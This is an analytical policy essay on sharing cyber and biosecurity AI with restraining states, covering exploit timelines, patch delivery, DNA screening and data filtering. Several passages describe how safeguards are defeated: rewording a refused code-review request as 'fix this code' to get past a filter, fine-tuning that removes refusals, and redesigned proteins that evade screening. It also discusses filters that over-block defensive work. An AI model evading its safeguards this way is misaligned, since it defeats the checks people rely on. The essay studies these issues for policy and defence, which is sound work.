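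In July 2025 hackers attacked dozens of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft investigated whether a leak from the programme had helped the hackers. That month it limited what it shared with members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those members had been receiving proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates a flaw by triggering it, but now get only a general written description, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025).

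Windows Central notes that Microsoft has not publicly proved that a member leaked the details, and that Beijing denies any part in the attacks. According to the security firm TecnetOne, Microsoft had already blamed a Chinese company for leaking details of a critical Windows flaw in 2012, and people suspected another leak in 2021.

Microsoft's new rule depends on the law of the member's country, regardless of what the member has done. That would be awkward for a restraining state, because its national cyber agency is part of the government and could hardly promise to keep flaws secret from it. The state could instead promise to keep early warnings from its intelligence service, but the supplier would have little way to check.

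Written descriptions may no longer be much safer than code. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of it, before the patch was public. Simon Willison, another developer, comments that such speed seems incompatible with how open-source projects keep new flaws secret while they prepare a fix. In October 2026, word of two critical flaws in PHP, a language behind most websites, got out early. Ezra and Zhang report that attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix was released.

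The risk also grows with the number of recipients. Suppose 30 restraining states receive early warnings and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking in a given month. The chance that at least one leaks that month is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. With five recipients it would be about 10%. The 2% figure is invented, but the example shows why a supplier may give early warnings only to a few favoured states, even when the agreement promises them to all.

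### Ways to limit the leak

In the 2008 study, Brumley and colleagues suggested encrypting patches. The manufacturer sends out the encrypted patch over several days and then publishes a short key, so that everyone can open the patch at the same moment. This includes countries with slow connections, where a large download might take longer than an AI model needs to write an exploit. The researchers noted that offline computers miss the key, and that users have to wait for a repair that already exists while some attackers may be using the flaw. A bigger problem for a slow state is that its engineers cannot test a patch they cannot open, so their 30 days and the attacker's one day would both start when the key is published.

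The study also considered disguising a patch among many meaningless changes. That could defeat a simple comparison tool but perhaps not a better one, and it might slow the program down. Mythos Preview built eight Windows exploits without source code, which suggests that obscurity now delays attackers only briefly.

Withholding the technical explanation seems to help even less. In the Firefox test, the model reproduced 14 of the 18 flaws from the changed code, the component's name and a severity rating, without Mozilla's advisory or the original report of the flaw. Delaying the explanation may hurt attackers less than a small response team, which needs it to decide which ten of 200 patches to install first.

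Existing ratings are a poor guide to that choice. Microsoft had judged exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws, but Mythos Preview reproduced 13 of those 14 and turned one into a full exploit. A supplier with frontier AI could do better by trying to turn every patch into an exploit before release. It could then send each restraining state a list of the patches its model had turned into exploits fastest, while keeping the exploits to itself. The list would add little to what attackers can learn from the patches, and a team of six could use it on the same day.

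Protective rules can also protect systems before the patch is ready. In the PaperCut campaign, a filter run by Cloudflare in front of one target stopped the attack. A rule kept on the supplier's or a contractor's own machines has an advantage over a downloaded signature because customers cannot read it. Attackers can still test the filter to see what it blocks. The filter also protects only traffic that passes through it, which may not include messages on the utility's internal network. A rule that is too broad could block legitimate commands to the pumps.

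Early delivery makes most sense when a state cannot install patches quickly. Xiao and colleagues point out that industrial control systems and medical devices often have fixed maintenance periods. A supplier could give a few such operators two weeks' notice and send engineers to install the patch, so that the file was never stored on a ministry's server. Early delivery would be harder to justify for a state whose office computers are slow to update because nobody has turned on automatic installation. Money for staff and spare equipment would reduce the time that state's computers stay unpatched without putting anyone else at risk.

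### Attackers who find the flaw without the patch

All these precautions help only if attackers learn about the flaw from the fix. An attacker with strong AI may find the flaw alone, in which case withholding the fix harms only defenders. Mandiant's negative average supports this view, as does an attack that Google stopped in May 2026. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that criminals had built an exploit for a flaw that had no patch, and that Google believes they developed it with AI. They planned to use it on a large scale, but before they did, Google discovered the flaw and worked with the software's maker to repair it.

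Withholding a patch would lengthen a state's exposure window. If attackers had an exploit seven days before the patch came out (an exploit time of minus seven), a state that needs 30 days to install the patch is exposed for 37 days. A state that never receives the patch is exposed for as long as it uses the program. Defenders have found more than 10,000 serious flaws through Project Glasswing, and Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. If that is right, unfixed flaws will not stay hidden for long.

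The argument is weaker when attackers are less capable. The PaperCut group used a cheap model and started from the patch, and nothing suggests that it could have found those flaws without the patch. A patch narrows the search from a whole program to a few changed lines, so publishing one helps criminals with limited money and skill, who need that help more than a state with its own frontier AI does.

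For widely used software, every other customer gets the patch, so withholding it from a state that forgoes frontier AI does not keep it from attackers. Once a patch is public, the supplier has no security reason to withhold it from anyone, and delay only leaves the recipient exposed for longer.

Secrecy is easier to justify when nobody can deploy the fix quickly and attackers probably do not know of the flaw, as with the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026. If publishing the method had allowed an attack within weeks, even the best-prepared states would have been exposed for most of the years they need to replace their encryption.

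By contrast, no other customer has a copy of the contractor's old program at the water utility, so an outsider would have to steal both the old and new versions to compare them. The supplier can send that patch with a full explanation as soon as it is ready, and the utility can take its 30 days to install it at much less risk.

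## Whether cyber AI can help defenders without helping attackers

Before anyone can patch the contractor's old program, an AI model has to find the flaw and someone has to prove that it is real. After the patch, the utility still has to watch for intruders and deal with any who get in. Some of these tasks are as useful to an attacker as to the utility, while others are of little use to anyone but the utility. What a supplier can safely share depends on how well it can separate the two kinds of task.

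### From finding a flaw to removing an intruder

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes to decide what the filters on Fable 5, its public model, should block. The classes are prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign, where "dual use" means useful for both attack and defence. The table applies these classes to the water utility, and only its last column comes from Anthropic.

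| Task | What the model does | What an attacker gains | Anthropic's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Reads the control program and reports the missing length check | The same report | High-risk if other widely available models would miss the flaw, otherwise low-risk |
| Proving they are real | Writes an overlong message that triggers the flaw | A weapon, or most of one | High-risk |
| Writing patches | Adds the length check | A hint about where the flaw was | Benign if the flaw is simple or already identified |
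| Detecting intrusions | Searches network records for suspicious messages | A way to test whether an attack gets noticed | Benign |
| Responding | Studies the malicious program and helps staff to isolate machines | Very little | Benign |

Finding flaws is hard to separate from attack because a report of a flaw contains the same information whoever asked for it. The skill also comes with general programming ability. Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to find flaws. The ability emerged as the model became better at reasoning about code and working on its own, so trying to remove it would probably make the model worse at programming.

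Anthropic instead draws its line by how hard a flaw is to find. It tries to block searches for flaws that other models would miss, and tolerates searches for the rest because attackers could find those anyway. This is sensible for a public model, but it denies a state without frontier AI help with the hidden flaws it is least able to defend against. Anthropic also treats security assessments of industrial control systems, which include the utility's pump controllers, as high-risk.

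Some searches favour a system's owner because they need access that outsiders lack. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for wrong settings in a test version of its own research platform, and it found and fixed several real problems. An attacker could read all those settings only if they already had access to the inside of the system.

A tool that proves flaws are real helps attackers more than one that only finds them, because the most convincing proof is a working attack. But proof comes in degrees. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets, from crashing a program to running its own commands on the machine. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never reached the last step in 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average. A supplier could therefore let a recipient's tool confirm a crash and go no further. The recipient would learn less, because a crash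 does not show how much damage an attacker could do.

Defenders have reasons to want AI that can attack as well as defend. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders can currently discover flaws in advance but struggle to predict how attacks will unfold. An agency that has never attacked its own networks may spend its time on flaws that no intruder could reach.

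AI that writes patches is easier to share if someone has already identified the flaw. The model then has to add a check without breaking the rest of the program, and an attacker has little use for the repaired program except to compare it with the old one and locate the flaw. But if the user asks the model to repair whatever is wrong, it has to find the flaws first, which is an ability attackers can also use.

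Detection is safer to share because it depends on the defender's own records. A model that spots odd messages to pump controllers needs a utility's network traffic, which an outsider does not have. An attacker could still test an attack against the detector repeatedly, changing it until it raised no alarm. A supplier that hosts the detector can notice and limit such tests. Responding to an attack depends even more on control of the network, since only the utility's staff can disconnect a controller or restore it from a backup.

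### Fable 5 and the request to fix code

The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 centred on the difference between finding flaws and fixing them. Fable 5 is the restricted model Mythos 5 with added filters that pass risky cyber requests to a weaker model. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* reproduces Anthropic's launch figures, which suggested that the filters worked almost perfectly. On a test using Firefox flaws, Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time and Fable 5 never did.

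Researchers at Amazon then found a way around them. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request and gives her account of the test in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked the models to "review the code for security issues". Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then turned the answers into scripts that tested the patches, which took several further steps and was done partly by hand.

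The American government restricted both models three days after their release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the alleged bypass as essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it, which is a request programmers make every day.

The scripts were more awkward because they could also be used for attacks. A good test for the water utility's patch sends an overlong message and checks that the new version rejects it, but an attacker could send the same message to a pumping station that still runs the old version. Moussouris argues that finding, fixing and testing form a single defensive routine, and that removing the part attackers want would make the model worse at repairing code.

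Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The evidence comes from Anthropic and an expert it consulted, although Anthropic says CAISI tested the filters before and after the repair and agreed they were extremely strong.

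Moussouris is right that the request was ordinary defensive work. The episode still exposed a weakness, because Fable 5 refused to review the code but did much the same job when the request was reworded. The flaws in the test code were simple, so the test did not show whether the reworded request would also have uncovered a flaw that only a frontier model could find.

Anthropic responded by training another filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic deliberately accepts these errors as a "safety margin", blocking many requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Moussouris objects to "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while attackers carry on. A restraining state with access only to the public model would face this problem on every repair.

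### Grading a bypass

Neither Anthropic nor the government had an agreed way to judge how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a bypass, or "jailbreak", on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or attack it works for.
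- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The combined score gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if the score seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would get CJS-0.

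Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have scored high, on the assumption that no other tool could have found it. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

That makes sense for deciding when to withdraw a product, but it measures danger against what attackers can already do and doesn't account for how well their targets are protected. A flaw that every scanner detects may still be exploitable at a waterworks that has no scanner. As open-weight models improve, more bypasses will score zero while states that are slow to protect themselves remain exposed.

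The companies that sell the models have also led the drafting of the scale. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety non-profit FAR.AI, has reported many bypasses to developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he complains that they listen but dispute the severity and set their own timetable for repairs. An agreement with restraining states could give the grading to a body that neither sells models nor regulates them, so that disputes over a technique would not be left to the supplier or its government alone.

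### Which safeguards survive a transfer

A supplier can try to separate defensive from offensive uses at several points, from choosing the model's training data to limiting the systems people can use it on. Most of these measures work only while the supplier runs the model.

**Training data.** A developer could leave exploits and attack manuals out of the training data. That may remove specialist knowledge, but a model can still learn much about attacks from ordinary programming material. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) concludes that filtering may give little or no resistance of its own to retraining for harm, although some researchers had hoped it would make models hard to retrain. The paper reproduced a filtered model's apparent resistance in an unfiltered one, using few resources, by changing how the model's parameters encode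 its behaviour. A filtered model can still have related knowledge that helps it learn the excluded material later.

**Refusal training.** Developers also train models to decline harmful requests. This stops casual misuse of a hosted model. However, *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for tampering, notes that retraining on a few harmful examples can suppress refusals. Even harmless retraining can weaken refusals, so a cyber agency that adapted a model to its own network records might damage the safeguards by accident. Many developers would miss this because they often test safety only on the original model.

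Researchers have tried to make models keep refusing harmful requests after tampering. One method, TAR, simulates tampering during training so that the refusals persist. Another, SEAM, is designed to make harmful retraining backfire. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested both and found that simple attacks could overcome them. In practice, few attackers need to defeat such defences. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations in their tests.

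**Filters on requests and answers** are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. They are stronger than refusals because users cannot retrain them, and the supplier can improve them after each bypass, as Anthropic did. AISI points out that filters, monitoring and bans all require control over access. A government with the weights could install a filter on its own computers, but the filter would restrain a dishonest employee, not the government itself.

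**Tools that return only a patch** take code but no instructions, as Claude Security does, so users can't direct them to do the riskiest task, proving that a flaw can be exploited. Someone who submitted stolen code would still learn about its flaws from the patch. If the supplier handed over the model with the tool, the recipient could bypass the tool and question the model directly.

**Restricting use to systems the user owns.** A service could accept only code or networks that the user has shown to be its own. That would work well for the contractor's program, since the state could register the few copies. It works badly for open-source software, which anyone may examine and which also runs in other countries' power stations. It also works badly for commercial software, because a customer's copy contains the same flaws as everyone else's. If the model itself is transferred, nobody outside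 the recipient's government can check what the model examines.

A government that holds the weights of a general model can get around all of these barriers. A lack of ability is a lasting barrier, because a small model that can only classify network traffic cannot write exploits even after its refusals are removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users will lack the skill or motive to strip safeguards, which is somewhat reassuring about ordinary customers but offers very little reassurance about an intelligence service.

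### When both sides search harder

If nobody can fully separate defensive tasks from offensive ones, sharing cyber AI will strengthen some attackers as well as defenders. Whether defenders still benefit overall depends on how the balance between attack and defence shifts when both improve.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model a race to find flaws in one system. It contains N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, and each searches at random. The expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

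E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is what the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender missed. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both helps the attacker. When both search a lot, the defender finds nearly everything, which leaves little for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern when AI makes searching easier.

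In their model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. That is too optimistic for a state that installs patches slowly. The last column of the table changes only this assumption, so that the state repairs just 30% of the flaws found for it.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Flaws left to the attacker if the state repairs all it finds | Flaws left if it repairs 30% |
|---|---|---|
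| 10 | 9 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 25 | 42.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 65.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 70 |

If a state repairs every flaw it finds, the danger is greatest when it and the attacker have each found half of the N flaws that exist. If it repairs only a share p of the flaws it finds, the danger is greatest when each side has found N/(2p). When p is below one half, N/(2p) is larger than N, so the danger keeps rising as both sides find more flaws. A supplier could help such a state more by raising the share it repairs than by finding more flaws for it.

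The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, although programmers constantly do, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the defender benefits if automated tools tend to find the same flaws. This is a reason to give restraining states even a modest AI model, because a ministry that searches its code with the same model that criminals use will find many of the flaws they would find.

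Matthew Ferren, a former American defence official, bases a policy on a similar hope. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, he argues for spreading AI tools as widely as possible among defenders, even if that lets some attackers have them. He says adversaries will get such models eventually, so he wants defenders to fix what they can before then. He compares this to open-source software and to bounties for reporting flaws, both of which reveal weaknesses but leave everyone safer. He still favours limits on China's access to advanced chips.

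Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe "trailing-edge organizations" that might miss out on AI's defensive benefits because they depend on old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor login. Many such organisations have escaped attack so far because skilled attackers are scarce and prefer richer targets. AI makes each extra attack cheap, so a criminal who would never have spent a week attacking a small waterworks may now spend a few dollars on computing to do it.

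Murphy and Stone accept that some of the protection reaches users, since people with Apple devices benefit from Apple's repairs. The contractor's program gets no such benefit. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) raises the related concern that a country's adversaries may use frontier AI while its own defenders can't get it because of price, infrastructure or another state's export decision. A state that is slow to install repairs would still face attacks if the tools were withheld from it. Ferren's argument for wide access therefore holds for such states only if the tools come with people to install the repairs.

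### Measurements from 2026

Mosk's study of Project Glasswing is the best test so far of what happens when defenders get a model first. It compared 13 large American organisations that had Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms that could not use it. The organisations with access each disclosed about 36 more flaws a month, more than double what they disclosed before. The number found by their own staff rose from about four a month to 32. Their speed at fixing flaws reported by outsiders did not measurably fall.

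The extra disclosures also did not lead to more attacks. The number of these organisations' flaws that attackers exploited within a month did not change, while the share exploited fell by about two-thirds. Mosk attributes this to the model finding flaws that attackers had not yet discovered. This is encouraging, but the disclosures did not reduce attacks. The results may also not apply elsewhere, because Anthropic chose the participants and Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules.

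A more serious gap for a restraining state is that the study measures when manufacturers released repairs, not when customers installed them. It covers the kind of organisation that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suits best. Outsiders may have gained a little in another way, because independent researchers who had worked only on the participants' code reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese companies' code after the launch, although part of their move away from the participants' code may have begun earlier.

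Evidence on attack is less comforting, because models are quickly becoming able to complete longer cyber tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of these tasks by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length models could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The simulated networks in AISI's tests at the time were small and undefended, so success in them was weak evidence that the models could break into a well-run bank.

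AISI has since built harder test networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result is better evidence of what someone who stole the weights could do than of what a customer could do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

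These tests measure attackers alone. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents against one another in contests where each had to break into other systems while protecting its own. When defenders had to keep their services running as well as block intruders, the study found no statistically significant advantage for attack. This suggests that attackers do not inevitably have the advantage over equally capable defenders. One reason, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), is that an attacker needs only one flaw to get in but usually has to take several further steps, each of which gives defenders a chance to detect the intrusion. A restraining state with good detection could therefore withstand some attacks that exploit flaws it failed to patch.

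### Matching tasks to delivery methods

The next table covers the risks of offensive spillover from a model stronger than those anyone can download. A weaker model would add little to what attackers already have.

| Task | Output sharing | Hosted service | Model transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Low if the supplier sends the finding with a patch | Low for registered code and patch-only tools; higher if users can instruct the model | High |
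| Proving they are real | Low if the supplier keeps the exploit | High; suitable only for vetted testers on named systems | High |
| Writing patches | Low for those who install them promptly | Low for flaws already identified | High, because a model good enough to repair code can also find its flaws |
| Detecting intrusions | Low, though a detailed signature can reveal a flaw | Low | Low for a narrow model |
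| Responding | Low | Low | Low for a narrow model |

A supplier could therefore give a restraining state a detection model to keep, let it submit its own code to a hosted repair tool, and withhold exploit writing. The state would lose little everyday protection. It would have the most trouble judging repairs, because the most direct way to test a patch is to run the attack it should stop. For the water utility, the supplier could send the overlong message to both versions of the program on its own computers and report that only the old one failed. The supplier would not have to share the message, but the utility's engineers would have to take the result on trust.

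## Whether biosecurity AI can protect without helping to build weapons

Once the water utility has installed its patch, the overlong message can do no more harm there. Few biological defences remove a weakness so completely. Viruses exploit features of the human body that nobody can change, so a good description of how to exploit them may stay useful to an attacker for decades. Suppliers therefore have reason to be more cautious with biological AI than with a code scanner, even when the recipient is the same trusted government.

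### People are harder to patch than software

AI can speed up the design of a vaccine, but several slower stages follow. The vaccine still needs laboratory tests, trials in people, a factory and someone to give each injection, and the body then takes a week or two to respond. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) likewise says that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing and clinics. A software manufacturer, by contrast, can send a patch to a million computers in a day at almost no cost.

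The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. An unchecked outbreak that doubled every week would grow from 10 cases to about 200,000 in that time. If an early alert let the work start two weeks sooner, there would be about 50,000 cases when the vaccine arrived. Even on this ambitious timetable, a state would have to rely on tests, isolation, masks and clean air for months.

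Lists of threats are also more dangerous in biology than in cybersecurity. A list of software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as owners install patches, but a list of the most harmful genetic sequences stays useful. According to the MIT Media Lab, companies that screen DNA orders against a public list cannot add a new threat without giving attackers a blueprint for it. A warning that some mutation would defeat a vaccine creates the same problem, because it gives attackers the same information as the health ministry.

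Defenders have one advantage in biology that they lack in software. An attacker can copy an exploit for nothing, but a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Someone who designs a harmful protein on a computer still needs DNA that encodes it, and laboratories usually order DNA from specialised companies. If those companies check their orders, the checks protect people in every country, including countries with no biological AI.

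### Four uses ranked by risk

The table ranks four uses of biological AI by what a thief or a dishonest government could do with a transferred model. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured all four on one scale.

| Use | What defenders gain | What an attacker could gain | Risk of transferring the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak detection | Earlier warning from clinical, genetic and environmental data | Some idea of which outbreaks the system would miss | Low |
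| DNA-order screening | A reason to stop and examine a suspicious order | A way to test designs in private, and perhaps the hazard list | Moderate; low if the list stays hidden on a host's computers |
| Vaccine and drug design | Candidates for laboratory testing | Help in designing harmful proteins | Moderate to high, depending on the model |
| Prediction of dangerous variants | Vaccines and tests prepared in advance | A ranked list of changes to try | High |

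Design is the hardest use to classify as protective or dangerous. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (2026) describes designed proteins that capture a biological agent for detection, and others that bind to a virus's surface and might treat infection. The same models could help someone create new toxins or variants that current tests miss. The kind of model also matters. According to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026), programs that predict a protein's shape mainly help people understand existing biology, whereas models that generate new sequences challenge screening more directly.

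In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, proposes four levels of access based on each tool's risk. At the lowest level, which includes a program that predicts how proteins interact, users need no checks. The highest level includes a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and on laboratory data about what those genomes do. Its users would have to document each project and work under their institution's oversight. NTI also says that security must be balanced against fair access.

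Sharing only outputs suits the riskiest models. The supplier might use such a model to predict which variants of a virus would escape a vaccine, then send the restraining state an updated vaccine without the predictions. The vaccine would reveal something about which variants worried its designers, but far less than the model would.

### AI-redesigned proteins and the repair of DNA screening

Most DNA-screening software compares an order with known dangerous sequences, which works well when the order resembles one of them. In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft began to suspect that AI could redesign a harmful protein so that its sequence looked unfamiliar but the protein might still work.

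Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) worked with DNA companies and other specialists to test DNA screening in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used open-source design software to produce variants of proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening tools. The test covered about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones.

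The researchers and the toolmakers then developed patches. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) reports that the patched tools detected 97% of the designs most likely to keep their harmful function. Since design software can produce thousands of variants, the roughly 3% that still passed is not negligible, but a customer who kept trying would also trigger many alarms.

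The test was done entirely on computers, so it did not show that any of the redesigned proteins would work. Later laboratory experiments with harmless proteins offer some reassurance. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) take them as evidence that the design tools tested may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and evades the repaired software. Their own study tested whether the repaired tools could recognise short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two of the four did so reliably for pieces of only 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), a quarter of the length American guidance set in 2024. The other two improved after upgrades.

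The protection that sequence screening offers may not last. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) describes current screening as able to rule out only known threats and their close variants. Better design software could produce working proteins whose sequences barely resemble known ones, and no screening company yet has a deployable tool that screens sequences by function.

Better software also helps only if companies use it and check their customers. *Compounding asymmetries* cites a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered DNA from 38 companies. Thirty-six, including 12 of the 13 in an industry screening consortium, shipped material from which someone could have rebuilt a pandemic virus. A restraining state might benefit more from a supplier's promise to make its own DNA companies screen properly than from another AI model.

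### How Microsoft shared the repair but not the details

Microsoft copied the way software companies handle an unpatched flaw. It worked in confidence with its partners for 10 months, helped to distribute the patches, and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted them, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The paper appeared in October 2025. Like the slow state in the patching example, a DNA company outside this group would have learned of the weakness at the same time as any attacker who read the paper.

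Publishing the result was also difficult, because other scientists needed the data to check it, but the data included designs that had evaded screening. Microsoft consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy specialists. Some wanted full openness so that others could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint.

The compromise was to publish the paper and deposit the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. IBBIS holds it in tiers, from low-risk summaries to technical data and the most sensitive software. A scientist who wants access gives their name, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The rules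 provide for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

This arrangement would suit a restraining state. Its DNA companies could install the repaired software without seeing the designs that had defeated the old version. Its scientists could ask to examine the evidence, and an expert committee would decide whether to let them, rather than a supplier or a foreign intelligence agency. Governments that doubted the cryptography warning of December 2026 had no comparable way to send an expert to check it.

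The arrangement has limits. A secrecy agreement cannot recover data that a scientist has leaked, and reviewers may find it easier to trust a famous university than a new institute in a poor country. An agreement to share defences could reduce the second problem by naming one laboratory in each state that forgoes frontier AI for the committee to vet in advance.

### A screening service that hides both the order and the list

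SecureDNA, a free service launched in 2022, uses cryptography to compare DNA orders with a hazard list without revealing either. The SecureDNA Foundation, a Swiss non-profit, maintains the list, and independent organisations run some of the computers needed for the comparison.

The DNA company's software cuts an order into overlapping pieces, as short as 30 letters, and turns each piece into a number. It disguises the number and sends it to several key servers. Each server applies its part of a secret key without learning what the number represents. The company's software then combines the replies and removes the disguise, which leaves a fingerprint that nobody could have calculated without the key servers. A separate database holds fingerprints made the same way from the hazard list, and if any of the order's fingerprints matches one of them, the order needs a closer look.

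In a simplified version with three key servers, let x be a piece of the order, H(x) the number made from it, and r a random number that the company keeps secret. The secret key is k = k₁ + k₂ + k₃, and each server holds one part.

1. The company sends H(x)^r to all three servers.
2. Server i returns H(x)^(r·kᵢ).
3. The company multiplies the three replies to get H(x)^(r·k).
4. The company removes r, which leaves the fingerprint H(x)^k.

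The arithmetic uses a system in which raising a number to a power is easy but working backwards is not feasible, so the key servers cannot recover x. Someone who stole the database would have only fingerprints, and could not test guesses against them without the key. The number of possible 30-letter pieces, 4³⁰ or about a billion billion, also makes guessing harder. The service must still limit each company's queries, because unlimited queries would let someone map the list by trial and error.

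SecureDNA avoids much of the exposure of a hosted code scanner because the host never sees the order in readable form. It also allows dangerous predictions to be used safely. The MIT Media Lab's design calls for blocking known threats and sequences that scientists predict would work the same way. A supplier with frontier AI could add many such predictions to the list, and a DNA company in the restraining state would benefit from them the same day without being able to read them.

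Hiding the list prevents a restraining state from checking whether the curators have left out a local threat or added a harmless sequence that its researchers need. The state could ask for one of its own scientists to join the curators, though each additional curator is another person who might leak the list. The service also cannot stop orders placed with companies that do not screen, or DNA that a laboratory makes on its own machine, unless the machine also screens.

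### Models trained without the dangerous data

A supplier that wants to hand over a biological model can try to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The best-known example is Evo 2, a model with 40 billion parameters trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) describe publishing the model's weights after excluding viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi from its training data. The model performed poorly on those viruses, as intended.

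The exclusion also removes defensive uses. A restraining state could use Evo 2 to study which mutations in human genes cause disease, but the model would be little help in developing a vaccine against a new human virus. The state would still depend on a hosted model or finished products for vaccine work.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The models trained on filtered text were much worse at questions on that subject but no worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge far better than models whose developers had added safeguards at the end of training, even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

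That is a stronger result than most safeguards on open models achieve, but it has two weaknesses. A filtered model could still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. The models were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a larger model may be able to work out more of what its developers removed.

Later work has been less encouraging. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that further training could quickly restore some of the knowledge of viruses that Evo 2's developers had excluded, and that the original model already contained some useful signals about those viruses. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), retraining also made Evo 2 better at modelling human viruses it had not seen. The retrained model could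 pick out variants that escape immunity, but only with a score of 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A score of 0.6 would be of little use to anyone planning an attack or designing a vaccine, but it shows that the effect of exclusion is not permanent. The cyber research also raised doubts about filtered language models, since an unfiltered model could be made to show similar resistance. A supplier should therefore judge a biological model by what it could do after a skilled team retrained it, rather than by what it can do on delivery.

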